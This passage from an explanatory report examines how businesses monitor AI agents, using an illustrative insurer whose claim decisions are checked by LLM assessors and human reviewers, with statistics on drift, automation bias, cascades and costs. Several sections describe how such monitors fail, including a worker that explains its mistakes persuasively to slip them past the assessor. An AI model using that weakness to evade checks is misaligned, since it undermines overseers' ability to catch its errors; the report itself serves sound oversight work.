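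The last row shows that the formula can give an impossible answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to estimates of how often models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three human-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. A business that does the same should take a zero to mean that there were too few flags to tell, rather than that there were no bad cases.

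### How uncertain is the corrected figure?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ f(1 − f) / n + (1 − π)² a(1 − a) / m₀ + π² c(1 − c) / m₁ ] / (c − a)²

where n is the number of live cases, m₀ is the number of known-good cases used to measure the false-alarm rate, and m₁ is the number of known-bad cases used to measure the catch rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the variance.

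With 10,000 live claims, 200 known-good cases and 100 known-bad ones, the insurer's standard error is about 1.25 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the bad rate runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the known-good cases. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the insurer would use about 240 good cases and 60 bad ones, which would lower the standard error only slightly, to 1.21 points.

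When an assessor is poor, the denominator c − a is small, so errors in the flag rate have a larger effect on the estimate. If c − a falls from 0.59 to 0.10, the same error has about six times the effect. Statisticians call c − a Youden's J. An assessor with a J of zero flags good and bad cases at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about the bad rate.

Ignoring the assessor and counting the errors in a human sample is sometimes better than correcting the flag rate. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better. None of the seven assessors they examined was accurate enough for the correction to give the better estimate, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another test. If the illustrative insurer reviews 300 randomly chosen claims and counts the bad decisions, the standard error is about 1.3 points. If it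 uses the same reviews to estimate c and a and correct the flag rate, the standard error rises to about 1.5 points.

### Combining a human sample with all the verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample as the main estimate and the assessor's verdicts to adjust it. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

human bad rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all claims − flag rate in the sample)

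where λ sets how much weight the assessor gets. Suppose reviewers check 300 random claims and find 18 bad decisions, or 6%. The assessor had flagged 14 of the 300, or 4.67%, compared with 3.95% of all claims. The sample therefore happened to contain more flagged claims than usual, and probably more bad ones. The best λ for this assessor is about 0.74, so the estimate becomes 6% + 0.74 × (3.95% − 4.67%), or about 5.5%. If the assessor were useless, λ would be close to zero and the insurer would be left with the plain human figure.

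The constrained maximum-likelihood method of Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimates the bad rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate together. It starts from six counts. The reviewed claims fall into four groups, according to whether they are bad or good and flagged or passed. The unreviewed claims fall into two groups, flagged and passed. The method then finds the three rates that make these counts most likely, by maximising

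n₁₁ log(πc) + n₁₀ log(π(1 − c)) + n₀₁ log((1 − π)a) + n₀₀ log((1 − π)(1 − a)) + N₁ log(f) + N₀ log(1 − f)

Here n counts reviewed claims. The first subscript shows whether the claim is bad (1) or good (0), and the second shows whether the assessor flagged it (1) or passed it (0). N₁ and N₀ count the unreviewed claims that the assessor flagged and passed, respectively, and f = cπ + a(1 − π), as before.

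When few bad cases have been reviewed, the search can settle on implausible rates. Shen and colleagues therefore limit the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate a to ranges supported by the reviewed cases, normally 75% intervals. If the assessor flagged nine of 15 bad decisions in the insurer's 300 reviews, the catch rate would have to lie between about 45% and 72%. If it also flagged three of the 285 good decisions, the false-alarm rate would have to lie between about 0.7% and 2.2%. More reviews make the ranges narrower.

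The limits make the estimate vary less, but they can bias it if the true rate lies outside them. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the gain from 10% more reviews. A version that treats cases separately according to the assessor's confidence achieved reductions of up to about 30%. These are the best results, and most came from tests with few human labels. The theory does not fully cover using the same labels both to set the limits and to make the estimate.

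Claims handlers already review every flag, so a simpler option for the insurer is to use all 300 audit reviews on passed decisions and add the errors the handlers find among the flags.

| Use of 300 audit reviews | Standard error of the bad rate |
|---|---|
| Random claims, correct the flag rate | about 1.5 points |
| Random claims, count the bad ones | about 1.3 points |
| Random claims, prediction-powered inference | about 1.0 point |
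| Passed claims only, plus the handlers' review of 395 flags | about 0.8 points |

The last design gives the narrowest estimate if the handlers judge the flags correctly. The statistical methods are more useful to a business that cannot review all its flags.

All these methods require the business to fix its sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people review next. If the insurer reviews more storm claims after finding an error in one, it needs to record the new selection rates and change the weights.

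### Why random samples detect drift slowly

Suppose the assessor's catch rate falls from 60% to 42%, as in the earlier control-chart example. It then misses 290 bad decisions a month instead of 200, and the share of bad decisions among its passes rises from 2.08% to 2.99%. The 18-point fall in the catch rate raises that share by less than one point because almost all passes are good in both months.

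To compare two periods, the usual formula for the number of cases in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting changes in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| What the insurer measures | Before | After | Cases needed in each period |
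|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions in a random sample of passes | 2.08% | 2.99% | about 4,700 |
| Catch rate on known-bad cases | 60% | 42% | about 117 |

A monthly sample of 480 passes is about a tenth of what the first method needs. The second method needs only 117 cases because every case is bad and therefore tests the catch rate. The insurer can usually reduce that number further by running the same cases through the assessor in both periods, because differences in difficulty between the cases then cancel out.

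The test also needs known-good cases to measure false alarms. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 known-good cases in each period. The claims handlers would probably notice the rise sooner, because the false alarms reaching them would double from 95 to 190 a month.

### Do the known cases resemble live ones?

The figure of 117 depends on the known cases resembling the bad decisions in live work. Suppose that 40% of the worker's real mistakes concern policy dates and 60% concern the damage to the food, and that the assessor catches 60% of each. A model update then cuts the assessor's catch rate on damage mistakes to 30% but leaves its rate on date mistakes at 60%. The overall catch rate is now 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. If the insurer built all its known-bad cases by changing policy dates, the test would still show 60%.

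The audit is the best source of realistic cases, but it finds only about ten missed decisions a month, so collecting 117 would take about a year. Handlers confirm another 300 bad decisions a month among those the assessor flags, but a test using these alone would contain only mistakes the assessor had already caught. The insurer can avoid this by mixing the two sources in the live proportion, 60% caught and 40% missed. It would then need about 47 missed decisions, or about five months of audits. Until then, it can use altered claims, as long as it reports the catch rate separately for each type of error.

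The correction formula also requires the assessor to treat bad and good cases as it did when the business measured its error rates. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the formula still works if the share of bad cases changes. Such a change can bias prediction-powered inference that uses an old sample.

A new worker can break the condition even when the assessor stays the same. Suppose the insurer's rival worker gets 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong but explains its mistakes more persuasively, so the assessor catches only 40% of them. The assessor flags 400 bad decisions and 90 good ones, which is 4.9% of the total. If the insurer applies the old catch rate of 60%, it estimates a bad rate of (4.9% − 1%) / 59% = 6.6%, but the true rate is 10%.

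*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of them correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse with one assessor and 22 points worse with another. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference. The assessors were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma.

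Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model being compared, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between them. But similar values don't guarantee a sound result. The shared correction still favoured the wrong model on maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were small enough to be chance.

### How reliable are the human reviewers?

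An audit treats the reviewer's answer as correct, so reviewers' mistakes change the estimated error rate. The table shows what could happen with a sample of 480 items that the assessor passed, ten of which should have failed.

| Reviewers' behaviour | Decisions marked bad | Estimated missed cases | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 10 | 200 | 60% |
| Overlook one bad decision in five | 8 | 160 | 65% |
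| See "pass" and accept half the bad decisions | 5 | 100 | 75% |
| Wrongly mark 1% of good decisions as bad | about 15 | about 300 | about 50% |

In the last row, reviewers who are right about 99% of good decisions would still make the assessor look as bad as if its catch rate had fallen to 42%. A second person should therefore check every error a reviewer reports.

Even careful reviewers miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. The two agreed on 72, or 90%, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement because most conversations had no defect. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real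 defect.

Reviewers also miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The participants corrected 82% of simple errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts. The insurer's auditors might similarly catch wrong sums but miss wrong interpretations of a policy. The gap may be smaller for the auditors, who should know the policy rules better than online workers know emissions accounting.

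A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants who had to enter the right figure after rejecting a wrong one made fewer corrections. An audit form that requires a written explanation only for "bad" ratings may therefore discourage reviewers from giving them. The insurer could ask for a short reason with every rating.

There is much less evidence on fatigue. Participants in that experiment each checked only ten tables, averaging 71 seconds per table for the first three and 48 for the rest. They may have sped up because they were tiring or because they were learning the task. The experiment can't show how accurate a claims handler is after six hours. The insurer could measure this by placing claims with known answers at random points in the working day and comparing accuracy by hour.

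### Deference to a verdict already seen

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it persists with new AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In an audit, this bias makes the assessor look more accurate than it is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided. When people worked without help, their labels overlapped with only 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When they could see the suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people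 who saw its suggestions, although its answers were the same.

The suggestions also made people agree with one another. When the screen highlighted the model's suggested labels in advance, all five people agreed on 38% of them, up from 8%. High agreement between reviewers who have all seen the same verdict is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Showing the suggestions didn't save time. The effect could be smaller for insurance claims, because most insurance rules are less open to interpretation than themes in a conversation.

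Hiding the verdict from reviewers is the obvious remedy, but an audit can easily reveal it by accident. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model's verdict. A file name, a queue called "passed claims" or a missing flag icon could also reveal it.

The worker's decision is harder to hide from the reviewer, who has to judge it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to make their own decision first. The insurer's reviewers could therefore decide each claim before they see the worker's decision, as the blind second assessor does.

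### Blind double review

A blind double review of the insurer's sample could work as follows:

1. Software mixes passed, flagged and known-answer claims, and removes the assessor's verdict and reasons.
2. Two reviewers independently decide each claim and record their decisions. Software then shows them the worker's decision, and each marks it as good or bad.
3. If they disagree, a third person reads the evidence and both sets of reasons, without knowing who wrote them or what the assessor decided. This step is called adjudication.
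4. Software stores the two original answers as well as the final one, so that the insurer can measure how often its reviewers agreed before adjudication.

If each reviewer misses 20% of bad decisions and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of bad decisions will get past both. But people can share a misunderstanding, as models can. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, only 21% of participants recognised that one technically correct figure was correct. Two reviewers drawn from that group would usually agree on the wrong answer, so the claim would not reach adjudication. The known-answer claims mixed in with the others can expose such shared mistakes.

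Adjudication also removes false findings. In another part of the study by Zhang and colleagues, a second reviewer tried to refute 147 suspected problems. The reviewer confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. Counting all 147 would have greatly overstated the number of confirmed defects.

Double review takes at least twice as many reviews as single review. The insurer can reduce that number by using a second reviewer only for the decisions the first reviewer marked bad and a random share of those marked good. It can use that random share to estimate how many bad decisions a single reviewer overlooks.

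### What a failed audit should trigger

The insurer should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results. Suppose the audit normally confirms ten bad decisions among 480 passes, and a month fails if it confirms 16 or more. Chance alone would cause about one month in 20 to fail. If the catch rate fell to 20%, about four months in five would fail, but if it fell only to 42%, a little more than one in three would. Because the audit would probably miss the smaller drop in any given month, the insurer also needs a limit for the known-answer test, and a failure on either check should trigger the same response.

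The first step is to stop software from carrying out decisions merely because the assessor passed them. The insurer can't review about 9,600 passes a month by hand at short notice, so it might hold refusals and large payments for a person to review, while releasing small payments that match the policy database. Refusals need review because a wrongly refused customer may give up without complaining.

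The insurer should then re-review earlier decisions, back to the last audit that found no problem. If it audits monthly, that could mean about 9,700 passes. Mechanical checks and a second assessor can pick out the most doubtful ones for people to read, and people can check a new random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors remain. An audit can easily miss a moderate fall in the assessor's performance, so the assessor may already have been performing worse at the time of that last audit. If the oldest decisions in the re-review contain as many errors as the newest, the insurer should go back further. Weekly known-answer tests help to show when performance fell, which reduces the number of decisions to re-review. The insurer also has to pay customers it wrongly refused.

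The insurer can look for the cause at the same time. It should first rule out a change in how the reviewers apply the rules. It can then run the assessor on the known-answer cases. If the catch rate has dropped, the traces may show a new model version, an edited prompt or a missing document. If the catch rate is unchanged, the worker may be making more mistakes, or mistakes of a kind the test doesn't include.

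After a repair, the assessor needs a retest before the hold ends. The retest should use cases that played no part in the repair and include errors like those that caused the failure. The assessor has to meet limits for both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate, because a prompt that only makes it stricter would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The insurer can then release decisions gradually and review a larger sample for the first few weeks.

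The same retest should follow every model update, even if no audit has failed. Fiedler points out that when the assessor changes, the business can run the new one on its existing labelled cases, so it needs no new human labels. When the worker changes, people have to label a sample of the new worker's decisions, because its mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The insurer should also run the known-answer test on a fixed schedule to catch changes that a provider does not announce.

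## What does this oversight cost, and when is it worth paying for?

A check is worth paying for when the errors it catches would have cost more than the check. A simple model check costs a cent or two at most, so people's time is usually the largest expense. Suppose the illustrative insurer pays $0.02 for a model check and $5 for a human review, and loses an average of $100 on each missed case, across small and large claims.

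### What each part costs

The price of a model check depends on the model and how much it reads. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had 13 hosted assessors make the same 120 short judgments and estimated the fees from published prices. GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive, at $12.18 per 1,000 judgments. JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probability, was the cheapest, at $0.044 per 1,000.

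Longer files cost more to assess. In *MCAIR*, an assessor that read the full record of a run used four to five times as many tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) as one that read only the final answer. Even so, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 211,386 judgments of agent records for about $288, or $0.0014 each, using inexpensive Qwen models. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), which assesses business assistants that look up documents before answering, estimates $0.014 per conversation turn. The insurer's $0.02 is therefore a cautious estimate for an assessor that reads a file once. Assessors that gather evidence cost far more. The one Sanayei and colleagues tested cost about $3 a run, and at that price the insurer would pay $30,000 a month to check every claim.

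Model checks add little delay. In the test by Li and colleagues, the median delay ranged from 0.15 seconds for JEV to 3.14 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most businesses can wait that long. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of the 53 respondents who answered a question about delay accepted response times of minutes or more. Voice agents are an exception because they have to keep up with a conversation. Human review adds much more delay because a flagged claim waits until somebody opens it.

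If a claims handler costs the insurer $30 an hour, a ten-minute check of a flagged claim costs $5. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running models was negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. A false alarm takes as long to check as a correct flag, and it delays a customer whose claim the worker had decided correctly.

Audits can cost more than the assessor they check. Reviewing 480 passed claims a month costs $2,400, while the first assessor and the review of its flags together cost $2,175. The audit finds about ten bad decisions, worth $1,000, which doesn't cover its cost. Its main value is in showing when the assessor has gotten worse. If the assessor's catch rate fell from 60% to 42% unnoticed, the insurer would lose another $9,000 every month.

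Engineering is the hardest cost to estimate. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, two spent months collecting and labelling test cases, and 15 had no formal test set. Tests also need ongoing upkeep because each new model version can break the old ones. If the insurer built 300 test cases with known answers and had two people review each one, the reviews alone would cost $3,000. Running the assessor on all 300 would cost another $6.

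### The claims example in dollars

Without any check, the worker's 500 bad decisions would cost $50,000 a month. The first assessor reads 10,000 decisions for $200, and claims handlers review its 395 flags for $1,975. The 200 missed cases still cost $20,000.

The insurer then gives the 9,605 passed decisions to a second assessor, which also has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. With an error correlation of 0.5 on the bad cases, it catches 60 of the 200 missed ones. If its false alarms are unrelated to the first assessor's, it also flags 94 good decisions. The extra cost is

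9,605 × $0.02 + (60 + 94) × $5 = $192 + $770 = $962

The second assessor costs about $16 for each of the 60 bad decisions it catches, so it pays for itself if a missed case costs more than that. If a missed case costs $100, the second assessor prevents $6,000 of losses.

| Monthly cost | No checks | First assessor | Both assessors | A person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks | $0 | $200 | $392 | $0 |
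| Human review | $0 | $1,975 | $2,745 | $50,000 |
| Missed cases | $50,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | $0 |
| Total | $50,000 | $22,175 | $17,137 | $50,000 |

The last column assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Even then, reviewing every claim would save no money, because one claim in 20 is bad, which makes the average loss $5 per claim, the same as the price of a review. The table leaves out the costs of audits and engineering, and assumes that handlers judge every flag correctly and in time to prevent the loss.

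The $16 depends on how many new bad cases the second assessor catches and how many good ones it flags. If C is the first number and F the second, the break-even loss per missed case is

[$192 + $5 × (C + F)] / C

The next table shows the result for different correlations and false-alarm rates.

| Error correlation on bad cases | New bad cases caught | Break-even with 1% false alarms | With 5% | With 10% |
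|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | $11 | $26 | $46 |
| 0.5 | 60 | $16 | $47 | $87 |
| 0.9 | 12 | $60 | $217 | $413 |
| 1 | 0 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

At $100 per missed case, the second assessor is worth buying in most of these situations, even at a correlation of 0.9 if it rarely flags good decisions. A false-alarm rate of 5% triples the break-even loss at a correlation of 0.5, so a vendor's cheaper but less precise assessor could cost the insurer more in handlers' time than it saves in model fees. The 1% column may slightly overstate the cost, because two assessors often raise some of the same false alarms. If their false alarms were also correlated at 0.5, only 47 would be new and the break-even loss would fall to about $12.

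A full panel, in which every assessor judges every item, multiplies the cost by the number of assessors, as Zhu and colleagues note. Five assessors would cost the insurer $1,000 a month in model checks. If a single flag were enough to send a claim to a person and the assessors' false alarms were unrelated, the panel would also send handlers about 466 good decisions, at a cost of $2,330.

### Sending only doubtful cases to the expensive check

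In staged checking, also called a cascade, a cheap screen checks every case and sends the doubtful ones to a stronger model. A person then reviews the cases that the stronger model flags or cannot settle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation ruled out most candidates.

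Li and colleagues built such a cascade from JEV and GPT-6 Astra. If JEV's stated confidence in its verdict was above a threshold, the verdict stood. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra decided. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV sent 31% of the cases to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two new and harder sets of questions, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but JEV sent it 74% of the cases, so the saving was only a quarter of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra alone.

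The business needs to test the threshold on its own work. In simulations by Li and colleagues, choosing the threshold that performed best on about 100 labelled cases carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious rule that allowed for the small sample cut that risk to about 5%.

The gap between JEV and GPT-6 Astra also depended on the type of question. JEV did about as well when the answer was in the text, for example when checking whether a document supported a statement. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles. A cheap screen might therefore catch a missing signature on a claim form but struggle with a claim where two policy exclusions interact.

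### The fall from 23% to 1%

A well-known example of such savings is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers' compute overhead, the computing they add on top of running the model itself, fell from 23% to about 1%. Both figures come from Anthropic, whose *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 23.7% for the first version.

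The first figure is an estimate. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and counted the tokens each classifier would read and write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the technical source for the second figure. It reports that the new system's overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's rounded figure.

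The researchers reached this saving in steps. They first had one classifier read each question and answer together, which made the system harder to evade but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute, read every exchange and passed on about 10%. This version cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the first redesign. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, so adding the first stage contributed a factor of only about two. The small classifier still used 77% of the remaining compute because it read every exchange. Finally, the researchers replaced it with an activation probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses the internal activity that Claude already produces while answering. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system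 flagged 0.05% for refusal.

A business can't assume its own assessors would become as cheap. These classifiers screen for dangerous material, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, rather than assess whether a worker has done its job properly. A business that rents its models also cannot normally build the probe.

Only vendors have published figures of this kind, because only they can measure the overhead across all their traffic. Even a vendor's figure is sometimes unavailable. For example, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reports that OpenAI describes the compute needed to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use as significant, but the paper gives no amount.

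### Bad cases that the first stage clears

If the cheap screen wrongly clears a bad case, the stronger model and the claims handler never see it, so improving those later stages won't help catch it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first-stage classifier to flag the vast majority of known bad examples, even though it also flagged many harmless ones. Those false alarms were acceptable because a flag only sent the exchange to the next classifier.

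Suppose the insurer adds a screen that costs $0.001 a claim. The screen sends 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions on to the current assessor but wrongly clears 50 of the 500 bad ones. The assessor catches 60% of the bad decisions it reviews, so it would now catch 270 instead of 300. The insurer would save $130 in model checks but lose $3,000 through the 30 extra misses.

The result changes if the second stage is an evidence-gathering assessor that costs $3 a claim and catches 95% of the bad decisions it reviews. The screen then saves about $21,000 a month but leads to about 48 more missed cases, which cost $4,750. Staging makes sense when the later check is expensive, since there is little to save on a cheap one.

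A cheap assessor can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one. A worker that explains its mistakes at length could therefore get more of them past a check that relies on the assessor's confidence.

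A stronger model may not help with those errors either. In another set of tests, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with complete confidence, and about 2% of them disagreed with the answer key. Some of those disagreements were mistakes in the key. Judged by the same key, GPT-6 Astra and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two cases, so sending the confident cases to GPT-6 Astra would have changed almost nothing. Finding the real errors among them takes evidence from outside the text, or a person who reviews a random sample of cleared cases.

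### When reviewers cannot keep up

The calculation so far assumes that the insurer can always buy another ten minutes of a handler's time. Reviewing the two assessors' 549 flags takes about 92 hours a month, more than half of one full-time job. If a storm tripled the number of claims, the reviews would take about 275 hours, and the insurer might not have the staff.

Software companies have already run into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

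Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many requests without comment. Requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from their first human review to approval.

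He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change took effect, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository. These measures can miss defects that surface slowly. The company may also not be typical, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools. The share of requests that passed review stayed level, but that is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient.

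Evidence from public code supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

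Security teams show what can happen when reviewers get too many false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, related to real attacks. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), analysts under such pressure switch off whole types of alert, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign. This is called alert fatigue. Many of the figures on how common it is come from industry reports, and Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the research on AI remedies had tested them in working security centres.

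The insurer's flags are far more reliable, since 76% are right. But that share depends on how many bad decisions the worker makes. If it made 50 mistakes a month instead of 500, the same assessor would raise 30 correct flags and about 100 false alarms, so only 23% of its flags would be right. The assessor would still pay for itself, with about $850 of costs against $3,000 of prevented losses. However, handlers who find nothing wrong in about three-quarters of the flagged files may start to review them less carefully and miss real mistakes.

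An organization can reduce false alarms by telling the assessor to stop flagging whatever keeps causing them, but such exceptions may stay in force for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one that covered a particular kind of attack. People add exceptions to solve an immediate problem, and nobody is responsible for removing them later. If the insurer tells its assessor to ignore missing receipts after a flood, it should give that instruction an end date.

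### Checking before the action or after it

A check before the payment can prevent the loss. A check afterwards causes no delay, but the insurer then has to get the money back. *MCAIR* notes that an assessor judging a finished run cannot intervene in it.

Suppose the insurer recovers $40 of every $100 it pays out on bad claims. If it pays before checking, the first assessor's 300 correct flags would save $12,000 instead of $30,000. The main drawback of checking first is that 95 good claims have to wait for a handler. Paying first would be better only if each wait cost more than about $189, which is unlikely when the claim is for a fridge of spoiled food.

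| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Harm from waiting | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim for spoiled food | Partly | Small | Before payment |
| Send a refusal letter | The decision, but the customer may have given up | Small for a day or two | Before sending |
| Book a hotel for a flooded family | Hardly | Large | Quick model check before, human review after |
| Add a note to an internal file | Yes | None | Random sample afterwards |

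Businesses already arrange some of their work this way. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can read systems but not change them, agents whose changes must first pass fixed tests in an isolated copy of the system, and customer-facing agents that need a person's approval at critical steps. Checks can also run while a model is acting. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower safety model should examine, and sometimes lets the main model reply before that examination finishes.

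### Does oversight cancel the savings?

For some work, a business may save little by automating because it has to check everything the automation does. The insurer's two assessors leave 140 bad decisions among the 9,451 that nobody has reviewed, or about 1.5%. Having people review all 9,451 would cost about $47,000 a month and prevent $14,000 of losses. But if each missed case cost $500 instead of $100, the losses would be $70,000 and the reviews would be worth paying for. The insurer would then be paying people to look at every claim again, as it did before it had any agents.

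Losses are rarely the same for every case, however, so checking can be concentrated where mistakes would cost the most. Paying $5 for a human to review a passed claim is worthwhile if the claim's chance of being wrong, multiplied by the resulting loss, is more than $5. With a 1.5% chance of error, that means reviewing claims on which a mistake would cost more than about $340.

Suppose a mistake would cost $1,000 on 5% of claims and about $53 on the rest, which keeps the average at $100. If large and small claims are equally likely to be wrong, each group accounts for $7,000 of the remaining losses.

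| Passed claims | Number | Bad decisions | Losses | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 473 | 7 | $7,000 | $2,365 |
| Small | 8,978 | 133 | $7,000 | $44,890 |

Reviewing the large claims prevents half the losses for about a twentieth of the cost of reviewing everything. For small claims, businesses can rely on the assessors, database checks and a random audit. Srikumar and Nguyen also favour matching oversight to risk, but they argue that businesses now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets instead.

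This approach works only if the insurer counts customers' losses as well as its own. When the worker wrongly refuses a $250 claim, the customer loses $250 and the insurer's accounts show a saving. An insurer that counted only its own losses would direct nearly all its checks at overpayments. It should price a wrongful refusal at no less than the customer's loss, plus the cost of handling the complaint.
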